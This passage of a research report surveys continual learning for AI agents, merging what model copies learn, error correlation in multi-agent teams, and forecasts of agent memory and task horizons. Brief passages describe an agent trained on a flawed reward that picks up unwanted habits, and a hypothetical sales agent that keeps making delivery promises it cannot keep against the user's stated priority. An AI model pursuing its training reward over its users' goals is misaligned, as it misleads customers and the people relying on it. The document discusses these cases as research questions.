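The sparse method forgot almost nothing, but it learned about half as much as the other two. One possible reason is that its memory layer was added to an existing model, while Lin and colleagues' model had one from the beginning. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also added memory layers to existing models and reports rapid learning with little forgetting.

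Google's Nested Learning lets different parts of a model change at different speeds. Fast layers adjust immediately to new information, while slow layers change slowly, which preserves what the model already knows. *Nested Learning* (2025) tests Hope, a model Google built on this principle, on continual learning, language modeling and long texts. Hope beat standard models on several benchmarks.

But Hope has between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. He said people still have to prepare the training data, and Google didn't test whether Hope could learn new skills in real-world settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of the Nested Learning paper, also doubts that the method is enough on its own.

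A third proposal is to use text for quick learning and weights for slow learning. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue that neither works well alone. Long contexts take a lot of compute and make models less reliable, and a frozen model can't adapt to a fundamental change in its work. Frequent weight updates, however, cause forgetting. In their design, the agent stores new experience in a long-term memory and can use it immediately. Occasionally, between tasks, the system replays those memories and trains the model on what they have in common. The web-shop agent would write down the UTC rule on the first day, and might start checking time zones routinely after being trained on a few dozen similar incidents.

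*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a method in which GEPA improves the prompt while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The rewards come from math, code and science problems whose answers a program can check, so the method doesn't depend on feedback from users. But a lot of office work has no answers that a program can check.

### Notes against training in Continual-ARC

Few experiments compare notes and weight updates on the same tasks. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) does so with puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver works out from examples how one colored grid turns into another. The main experiment has 200 puzzles, made from 25 rules that each come up eight times, with gaps between appearances and a new grid each time. The agent can submit an answer or ask for a worked example. It loses one point for each wrong answer or requested example,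 and 16 for failing a puzzle.

After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues froze the agent and gave it two tests, one with new grids for the 25 familiar rules and one with 100 rules it had never seen. They compared how much of its budget it used with how much the same agent used when its memory was wiped before every puzzle. The saving is (U₀ − U) / U₀, where U₀ is the share of the budget the wiped agent uses and U is the share the experienced agent uses. If the wiped agent uses 50 percent of the budget and the experienced agent uses 40 percent, the saving is 20 percent.

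The student was a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with nine billion weights. A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, served as its teacher in some runs.

| What the student carried over | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| The teacher's notes | 6% | None measurable |
| The teacher's notes, with expert instructions for both | 34% | None measurable |
| Stored examples, replayed automatically | 37% | −1% |
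| A library of tested programs | 65% | 3% |
| Weights trained on the teacher's moves | 57% | 29% |

The expert instructions told the models to write a program for each rule, test it, store it and reuse it. With similar instructions, a third model, GPT-6 Luna, saved 62 to 72 percent on familiar rules in three different harnesses. So the models could store what they needed, but mostly didn't unless told how. The harness could also cause failures. Lorica's example of a framework that seldom loaded the right rule matches this experiment, in which the teacher model played using its own notes.

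Only training the weights produced a clear saving on new rules. As the student played, the teacher gave the reply it would have made in each situation, and the training moved the student's replies toward the teacher's. Part of what the student learned was how to use the harness. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simpler setup without one. After training, it solved between 47 and 52, more than in either setup before, so it had probably also become better at the puzzles.

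Every lesson came from a stronger model, so this was more like an apprenticeship than learning from experience. Lenton and colleagues also tried methods without a stronger teacher, including reinforcement learning from the student's own results, but these failed. The best models have no stronger model to learn from, so the result doesn't show that they could improve themselves this way. Most runs also used relatively small models, on the easiest of the study's three sets of puzzles.

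### Can skill be written down?

Researchers disagree about whether agents need to change their weights. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects larger systems to develop something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, consider the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck.

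The best argument for notes is that they already work for many things a new employee has to learn, such as what a column means or which supplier needs two weeks' warning. Stronger models also need less spelled out, just as an expert can see when the note "check the time zone" applies but a beginner gets little use from it. A model's weights don't change on the job, but developers release new models every few months, and Carlini's compiler improved most when a better model arrived.

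The counterargument is that some skill is tacit, meaning people have it without being able to state it fully. An experienced programmer may glance at a long error log and open the right file first. She can offer a few rules if asked how she does it, but a beginner who memorizes them still won't be as fast. Her skill comes from reading thousands of logs, most of which she has forgotten, and no list of rules captures everything she learned from them.

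Continual-ARC comes close to testing this. The teacher solved 98 percent of the puzzles while following the expert instructions, and left the student all its notes and programs. The student got better at unfamiliar rules by copying the teacher's moves, but not by using the notes and programs. It may have been too weak to use good notes, but even the teacher, using its own notes and the expert instructions, saved only 7 percent on new rules, which could be noise, and GPT-6 Luna saved nothing measurable. Notes are probably enough for facts and procedures but not for general skill, though grid puzzles are weak evidence about accounting or law.

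Firms keep some knowledge in documents, such as contracts, manuals and customer records, and some in their employees, who know which customer's threats to ignore and when a schedule looks too optimistic. Some of what employees know is unwritten only because nobody took the time, and here agents may do better than firms, since writing takes them little time. The rest is tacit skill, which is hard to write down. In an agent system with frozen weights, this skill comes from the model's developer, who supplies the same skill to the firm's competitors. Findings that depend on employees building up tacit skill in one workplace therefore don't apply to such a system, however good its notes are. They could apply if developers trained a separate version of a model on each firm's work.

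### Merging what separate copies learn

If copies of a model learn in different workplaces, their developer will want to combine what they have learned. In principle, each copy starts from the same weights and trains on its own work. The developer then merges the changes into one set of weights, sends it to every copy, and repeats the process.

The two-weight model shows how averaging copies can undo part of what each has learned. Both weights start at 1. One copy learns that the answer to question B is 3, so its first weight rises by 2. Another learns that the answer to question C, which uses only the second weight, is 5, so its second weight rises by 4. Averaging the two copies gives weights of 2 and 3, which keeps only half of each change. Adding both changes to the original weights gives 3 and 5, which answers B and C correctly.

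But if the second copy had worked for a customer whose correct answer to B was −1, it would have lowered the first weight by 2, and the two changes would cancel out. The merged model would have learned nothing, even though each copy had learned its own job perfectly. How much learning survives a merge depends on how far the copies' changes overlap and conflict. Sparse updates might help, because copies that study different material should mostly change different slots. However, Lin and colleagues trained one model at a time, so they didn't measure how much would survive a merge.

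The closest evidence comes from pooling experience before training, so nothing has to be merged afterward. Lenton and colleagues had one student learn from two or four users at once, each with 25 rules of their own. Its saving on new rules was 29 percent with one user, 40 percent with two and 39 percent with four. More varied experience seems to have helped, though four users helped no more than two. Cursor also pools its users' sessions to train a single model, Composer.

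Pooling requires the developer to gather everyone's records in one place, and the model may reveal to one user something it learned from another. Lenton and colleagues raise this risk but didn't measure it, because their users had only puzzles, not private data. Training each copy where its records are already stored and then merging the weights could avoid gathering the records centrally, but the merged weights might still expose one customer's information to the others.

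## Does combining different models make an AI team more like a workforce?

A firm's employees learned their trades in different places, so when one misses a fault, a colleague may well notice it. Copies of one model all had the same training, and merging what each one learns afterwards would keep them alike. Developers have four ways to make the members of a team differ.

Suppose one agent has written the payment code for a web shop and a second agent will review it. The developer can give the reviewer a role prompt, such as "you are a suspicious security expert", or its own memory with notes on past payment failures. The developer can also run the reviewer on a version of the model fine-tuned on payment code, or on another company's model. Whichever the developer picks, the reviewer is useful only if it catches mistakes that the first agent missed, however different the wording of its review.

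### Role prompts and separate memories

Role prompts are the easiest way to vary a team, but the evidence for them is poor. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested them on 23 small models. Three copies of a model answered a question, read each other's answers and then answered again. Some teams had three nearly identical personas, and others had three that were as different as possible (one persona was a Zen master who speaks in koans). Near-identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points on three of the tests, compared with no personas. Varied personas usually lowered it less. But making the personas more different didn't make the agents' first answers disagree more often.

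Larger models may handle personas better. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), teams of GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.267 for creativity with different personas and 0.269 without. The personas did make their ideas less novel and more useful. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents had personas from a library of 20, and the more varied groups did no better.

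Role prompts therefore seem to change tone and emphasis, and sometimes lower accuracy, without making copies of a model fail on different questions. This doesn't apply to roles that divide up the work. A tester that runs the payment code may catch a fault the writer missed, because it sees error messages the writer never saw. The title of "tester" probably contributes little.

Separate memories also give agents different information. An agent with a note on what the "date" column means will avoid a mistake that a copy without the note makes, but the two copies will still share any weakness in reasoning that comes from their weights. It is hard to judge how much separate memories matter from experiments that compare bare models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that researchers should compare whole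 configurations, including memory, tools and harness, but their own experiment leaves these out.

Giving each agent its own memory also conflicts with the shared memory that developers are now building. Agents that all read the same notes lose one of the few differences between them.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

Fine-tuning changes which questions a model gets wrong, since the student model in Continual-ARC solved many more unfamiliar puzzles after training. But that doesn't show whether two copies with different training would fail on different puzzles. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It covers 349 models on a public leaderboard, many of them presumably fine-tuned from the same few originals. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42 percent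 of the time on average, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer about 7.

Unrelated models already agree on a lot of wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, two models gave the same wrong answer on an average of 60 percent of the questions they both missed, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. For a Google model and one from the AI company Writer, the figure was more than 99 percent, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies.

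This matters for the web shop because a reviewer that makes the same mistake as the writer will approve it. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models weaker than itself. When a judge and the model it was marking had chosen the same wrong answer, the judge marked that answer correct.

Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy of majority voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that the models that fail a question choose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

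Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since people also fall for tempting wrong options. Tieman and Markou corrected for how attractive each wrong answer was, and the 38 models they compared still shared more errors than chance would produce. To test whether an observer could predict which pairs of models would fail together, they collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them by meaning and by shared patterns in the text. They measured shared patterns by how much better a file-compression program did on two answers together than on each separately.

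Differences in meaning barely predicted how often a pair shared errors. The corrected rate of shared errors was 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. With the compression measure, the rate fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The correlations behind these results are weak, but they suggest that two agents whose reviews make different points may still have the same blind spots.

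### How many independent members does a team have?

There is a standard formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of a team. Let N be the number of members and ρ the correlation of their errors. If ρ is 0, one member's error says nothing about another's. If ρ is 1, they all err together. The effective team size is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the reliability of the members' average. Averaging N independent estimates divides the variance of the error by N. Correlated errors cancel less, so the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent members. The effective size is the number of independent members whose average would be equally reliable.

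With ten agents and a correlation of 0.8, the effective size is 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, a thousand agents have an effective size just under 1.25.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

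### Ceilings for same-model and mixed teams

Max Ringelmann, a French engineer, found over a century ago that people pull less hard per person when more of them pull on a rope. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar decline in teams of up to 30 agents. They replace the fixed correlation with one that can fall as the team grows, so the effective size becomes:

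N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^−β)

When β is 0, this is the standard formula with c in place of ρ, and the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. When β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's main case is a team of copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, though they also tested teams of several other models. The agents answered alone, then revised their answers twice after reading everyone else's. Mixed teams had equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. The table shows the fitted ceilings and the effective sizes that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured with 30 agents.

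| Test set | Ceiling, Qwen only | Ceiling, mixed | Measured, Qwen only | Measured, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (academic multiple choice) | 1.18 | 1.86 | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| GSM-Hard (math word problems) | 1.74 | 2.85 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 1.24 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 1.27 |

(The Qwen team slightly exceeds its GSM-Hard ceiling because the fitted β there is just above zero.)

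Mixing models raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it, because β is 0 for the mixed teams on all three tests. This contradicts the abstract's claim that mixed teams escape the ceiling. The ceilings for mixed teams also look too high. With the fitted c, the law predicts an effective size of 1.80 for 30 mixed agents on MMLU-Hard, well above the 1.34 that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured.

Some of the improvement may also come from Qwen making up a smaller share of the team. On GPQA, all-Llama and all-Ministral teams had ceilings of about 1.8, the same as the mixed team's. On MMLU-Hard, these single-model teams had ceilings between 1.4 and 1.6, so mixing seemed to help there.

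These figures count how many different answers a team gives, which isn't quite the same as how independent its errors are. If all 30 agents give the right answer, the effective size is 1, even though the team made no errors. Wrong answers can also inflate the count. On GSM-Hard, 30 Qwen agents that only reread their own answers had an effective size of 6.1, against 1.8 for agents that read each other's, largely because the first group gave many different wrong numbers. The majority vote was right 28 percent of the time in the first group and 26 percent in the second, a difference that could be chance. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether each Qwen agent was right or wrong, the ceiling on effective size for debating teams was between 1.1 and 1.2 on every test.

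They also fitted the standard formula to three studies of human groups, in which people pulled ropes, shouted or mapped a crisis. The implied correlations were between 0.02 and 0.35, compared with 0.56 to 0.85 for debating agents. The comparison is loose because people pulling a rope together try less hard and coordinate poorly, which is a different problem from making the same mistake. The forecasting figures are a fairer comparison because they measure errors in both groups.

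### When agents read each other's work

Mixing models brings different abilities into a team. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimization tasks, such as packing circles into a square or finding a short route through 100 cities. A program scored every solution from 0 to 1. Each model was best on two of the six tasks where scores clearly differed. Claude scored 1.00 on packing circles but 0.21 on a problem about sets of numbers, where Gemini scored 0.61.

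Ann and colleagues then compared ways of working together, with the same budget for each. They measured how much interaction improved the result over having the same agents work independently:

| How the agents work together | One model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent revises the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One solves, one reviews, one refines | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
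| A planner divides the task among the others | −0.163 | −0.145 |
| Independent proposals, which one agent then combines | +0.012 | +0.016 |

In the first three arrangements, interaction helped teams built from a single model and hurt mixed teams. Ann and colleagues attribute this to agents staying close to any complete solution they read, so the mixed team loses the variety it started with. They call this loss the interaction tax. Mixed teams avoided it when the agents proposed solutions without seeing each other's.

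The explanation is plausible, but their measurements don't establish it. They report that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 after interaction. But they measured the lower figure in the arrangement with independent proposals, after one agent had combined them, and that arrangement kept its benefit. After debate, the distance was 0.312, so the debating agents had barely converged. Repeated attempts by a single model were also 0.312 apart, so by this measure three different models were hardly more varied than one model trying several times.

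The benefit of mixing also depends on the task. In a separate experiment on three tasks, mixed teams scored 0.188 higher than single-model teams. Without one of the tasks, a problem named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, the advantage shrank to 0.014, which could be noise. GPT-4o gave the same trivial answer to that problem every time, and the answer happened to score 0.71, so mixed teams did well on that problem because they included GPT-4o.

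The correlations between the models' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.50 on the 100-city route, from 0.05 to 0.17 on the number sets, and from −0.45 to −0.20 on designing drug-like molecules. On the Erdős problem, Gemini's score never varied, so only the correlation between Claude and GPT-4o could be calculated, which was 0.18. All of these correlations could easily be due to chance, because Ann and colleagues ran most conditions only five or ten times. They also can't be compared with the forecasting correlations, which are based on errors across many questions rather than repeated attempts at one task.

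Ferreira and colleagues found a much smaller loss from interaction on questions with definite answers. In their study, 80 mixed teams of three debated for three rounds, and each was compared with a vote among nine separate answers from the same models. The debates were right 88.4 percent of the time and the votes 89.4 percent. Mixed teams did correct errors through discussion, overturning 64 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43 percent for single-model teams. But voting was still slightly more accurate and cost less.

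Criticism seems to help more when the fault is easier to find. In one of Ann and colleagues' tasks, models had to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. Mixed-model debates produced a valid solution in all ten runs, and single-model debates did so in two. Another task, choosing numbers so that no three were evenly spaced, is harder to check by eye. Mixed-model debates failed in all ten runs of that task, while single-model debates succeeded in six.

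For the web shop, this suggests having agents on different models look for faults separately, then combining their lists. These experiments are weaker evidence about the rest of the project because their agents mostly worked on the same problem, whereas the agent building the checkout page has to read the payment code that another agent wrote.

### Choosing the members

Teams of the most accurate models tend to be redundant because strong models share many errors. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, propose a method for choosing teams that accounts for these shared errors.

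Suppose two models are each right on 70 of 100 questions. They might both be right on 60 and both wrong on 20, with each alone right on 10. Or they might both be right on 50 and both wrong on 10, with each alone right on 20. The second pair is more useful because one of the two is right on 90 questions, not 80. Teng and colleagues measure the overlap with a statistic called Yule's Q. Let a be the number of questions both models get right, d the number both get wrong, and b and c the numbers that only one of them gets right:

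Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Q is 0.85 for the first pair and 0.11 for the second. Teng and colleagues also measure how differently the models spread their probabilities over the possible answers, since two models can both be wrong but favor different options. They put accuracy and the two measures of difference on comparable scales and add them with weights of 1, 0.13 and 0.05. They then search for the team of three with the highest total.

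The experiment used 11 models of similar size. On seven test sets, teams chosen by this method were right 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 74.7 percent for teams chosen on accuracy alone. The gain of 0.8 percentage points came entirely from three test sets, because both methods chose the same team on the other four. On six further test sets, the gain was 0.3 percentage points.

These gains are real but small. Choosing by accuracy alone had already added 2.8 points over choosing at random. Similarly, Ferreira and colleagues found that teams of three strong models were right 94 percent of the time and teams of three weak ones 76 percent. Spanning more model families brought no benefit once they accounted for the members' strength. A manager choosing between a better model and a more varied team should usually take the better model.

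### Knowing who knows what

Research on human teams often separates differences in background, such as age, from differences in knowledge that the job requires. The two can go together in people, since someone who has worked for forty years has usually seen things that a new graduate hasn't. A prompt can give an agent an age but not the experience that comes with it. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) tested personas built from age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on average when the prompt named one of these and fell by 0.9 points when it named all four.

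Differences in knowledge help a team only if the members can find the right person to ask. They can do this when each member remembers some things and everyone knows roughly who remembers what, an arrangement the psychologist Daniel Wegner called transactive memory. When a letter about customs duties arrives at a firm, whoever opens it passes it to the colleague who handles imports. That colleague learns a little more about customs, and the others know whom to ask next time. As a result, the firm can draw on far more knowledge than any one employee has.

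Together, the models in the Colombian law test had most of the knowledge they needed, but they lacked a directory of which model knew what. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting produced the right answer to only 84.3 percent. A perfect guide to which model to believe would have raised accuracy by 14 points, far more than any of the gains from choosing which models to include.

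A team has to identify which member to trust on each particular question, which is hard to learn when the models have similar strengths. A general ranking of the models isn't enough. Teng and colleagues used practice questions to learn how much weight to give each member of a team, but this did only 0.07 points better than averaging the members' probabilities. Agents' stated confidence doesn't help much either. When Bertalanič and Fortuna took it into account, accuracy changed by no more than 1.3 points on average.

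The directory is easier to build when abilities differ by type of task. Ann and colleagues' scores could serve as a directory: a lead agent with those scores in its memory would send circle packing to Claude and the number sets to Gemini. An agent can read the scores from a file in its first minute, while people need months of working together to learn who is good at what. The file would need updating whenever a developer replaced one of the models.

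A team of agents has a second use for a directory when its members keep separate memories. If one agent keeps the notes on payments and another keeps those on shipping, the others need a directory to find the right one to ask. Wegner's mechanism can then operate even among copies of one model, as long as the harness lets them ask each other. A team whose members all read the same notes doesn't need it. In this respect, copies of one model with well-divided memories may resemble a workforce more than models from three companies that all answer the same question and vote.

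### Different skills or different aims?

Employees differ in what they want as well as in what they know. Sales staff who earn commission may promise delivery dates that they know the factory can't meet, so explaining the production schedule to them won't solve the problem.

Fine-tuning could create something similar. Suppose a developer trains one agent to close sales and another to deliver on time, then has them run a shop together. The first agent will probably write better offers, which is a difference in skill. It may also keep promising early delivery dates after the user has told both agents that punctuality matters most. That would be a difference in aims, in the sense that the agent still pursues what its training rewarded when the team's goal requires something else.

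Combining different models may make an AI team more like a workforce. Cursor's Composer picked up unwanted habits because its training rewarded something slightly different from what users wanted. Two agents whose rewards were wrong in different ways could end up working toward different goals on the same project. The risk seems lower if developers train both with the same reward and vary only the subject matter, such as payment code for one and shipping code for the other.

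The experiments on voting and debate can't show whether this happens, because every member worked toward the same right answer or the same score. A direct test would train two copies of one model on different rewards, then give both the same goal and the same information, including the delivery schedule. Researchers would compare them with a pair trained on one reward. If the first pair made more promises it couldn't keep, and supplying the schedule didn't help, the cause would more likely be different aims than a lack of information. The researchers would also have to check that both copies could plan deliveries equally well, since poor planning could also lead to promises they couldn't keep.

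If such a test found conflicting aims, research on rivalry between departments would become relevant to some agent teams, but the remedies would differ. A firm might pay its sales staff a bonus for on-time deliveries. An agent has no use for a bonus, so its developer would have to change the training reward and retrain it.

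## How soon are these differences expected to shrink?

Persistent memory, continual learning, longer runs and mixed-model teams could each arrive without the others. An agent could work for a month with frozen weights and good notes, or a model could retrain every night but work only with copies of itself. Forecasters use the same words for different things, which explains some of their disagreement about dates.

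### Memory

Memory probably needs the fewest breakthroughs. Developers can already buy notes, search tools and offline review, and the main forecast is that models will use them better. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that "prosaic" continual learning, which requires no theoretical advance, will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It argues that newer models handle long contexts better and are less distracted by irrelevant notes. For example, the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it.

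This is one person's experience with two models, and others have had worse results. Pathways AI complains in an essay on the future of agents that Claude's memory still adds irrelevant context to its answers, such as how a question about fruit flies relates to the user's job search.

In Pathways AI's scenario for 2028, large groups of agents store and retrieve gigabytes of knowledge. Storing that much is easier than retrieving it. A gigabyte of English text is roughly 250 million tokens, and Anthropic's wiki test already started from 420 million. But the largest context windows that Transformer mentions hold about two million tokens, so an agent could see less than 1 percent of a gigabyte at once. The scenario therefore depends on the harness finding the relevant text, which current systems often fail to do.

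Researchers could test the forecast by giving successive models the same tasks and notes, and comparing each model's scores with and without the notes. If notes helped the models of late 2027 no more than they helped those of 2026, the forecast would look wrong, even if the newer models scored higher overall.

### Learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that the lack of continual learning is a lasting bottleneck. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, and rated them five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts. His main complaint was that they didn't get better, whereas his human editors had improved by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the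 next student written notes on what went wrong.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032, AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He saw no obvious way to add this ability to current models but thought seven years was long enough for someone to find one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic, saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer quotes both, but neither quotation includes a test for whether the problem has been solved.

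Patel's test is whether, after six months, an AI video editor understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. A much weaker standard would require only that a product learn enough from its work for customers to find it useful.

By the weaker standard, Douglas has a reasonable case. Cursor retrains Composer on its users' sessions in cycles of about five hours. Trajectory, a startup, lets a customer connect an open model to its work applications, collect data on the model's performance and retrain it automatically. Inc. Russia reports that Harvey and Rogo use Trajectory to train models in contract analysis and company valuation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had suggested something close to this in a reply to Patel. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had made it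 easy to use.

The prediction failed by Patel's standard. Composer's measured gains were 2 or 3 percent, and the best system in the Continual Learning Bench study achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Trajectory's customer list shows demand for learning but not how much the models learn.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November 2026 study in which a model with 27 billion weights directly edited some of them. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen math problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. But the model ended five of the eight reported sessions by withdrawing its edit, and every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build up. The newspaper found no independent replication.

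Patel's forecast for 2026 has held up better than Douglas's. In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would release something they called continual learning, that it would be real progress, and that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He may since have shortened that estimate, because Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) discusses him among forecasters who have moved toward shorter timelines.

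In a reply to Patel's essay, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, gave even odds that flexible online learning would arrive by the end of 2028. In the scenario, developers fine-tune models on new data every week and later every day, clumsily in early 2027 and better by the middle of that year. Cursor already updates Composer more often than that, so update frequency doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

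Greenblatt's reply is that models are worse than people at judging whether their own work went well, and that they learn less from each experience. He thinks both weaknesses are matters of degree and are improving. Ilya Sutskever sounds less confident. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, said in October 2025 that the remaining problems were tractable but difficult, and that general AI was a decade away.

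In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but with methods he and Javed are developing. He is skeptical of language models, which he thinks represent about a quarter of intelligence. If he is right, continual learning could arrive soon, but not in the agents that companies now use.

The 2028 date would look doubtful if, in late 2027, an agent with six months' experience at a firm handled unfamiliar work there no better than a fresh copy with the same notes. An AI editor that passed Patel's test in 2027 would be evidence against his later range, though he would want to see similar results in other jobs.

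### What METR's time horizon measures

The usual evidence on run length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The same curve also gives a horizon for 80 percent success, which is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses:

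| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

These figures imply a k of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6. On the resulting curve, it has a one-in-three chance of completing a task that takes a person 40 hours. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled while the 80 percent horizon rose by less than half, but the intervals are too wide to support a firm conclusion.

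A horizon of 12 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, and an agent may finish such a task in one hour. A system can also run for weeks on a series of tasks that would each take a person an hour. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended. A longer horizon also doesn't show that an agent can do ongoing work, such as maintaining a web shop, because METR's tasks have an end point.

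### How long systems run now

Cursor's conversion of a codebase took more than three weeks and is among the longest documented runs. The run that produced Carlini's compiler lasted two weeks, although the individual agents were short-lived. The agents chose their own tasks, and Carlini stepped in when they got stuck on the Linux kernel.

Products for ordinary users are moving the same way, though people still approve the risky steps. In October 2026 Anthropic began testing Claude Duet, an assistant that keeps working after the user leaves. According to Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude*, a Vietnamese report, Duet asks before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes data. It is available only through a waiting list in the United States.

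### From a week to several months

METR's latest results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If this is METR's usual 50 percent measure, the models still fail half of such week-long tasks.

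METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier set of tasks. The update adds much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates, so the measured time horizon of a week is probably less certain than older measurements of an hour.

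The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent.

Forecasts of longer tasks mostly extrapolate this trend. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame covered, mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

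Neither date requires progress to speed up. If a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches one month of work around the middle of 2027 and three months around the end of that year. The mid-2028 date therefore leaves about half a year for progress to slow or for models to become more reliable.

### The case against extending the line

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons therefore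 required little improvement in ability. But difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range, so this result doesn't by itself predict a slowdown on longer tasks.

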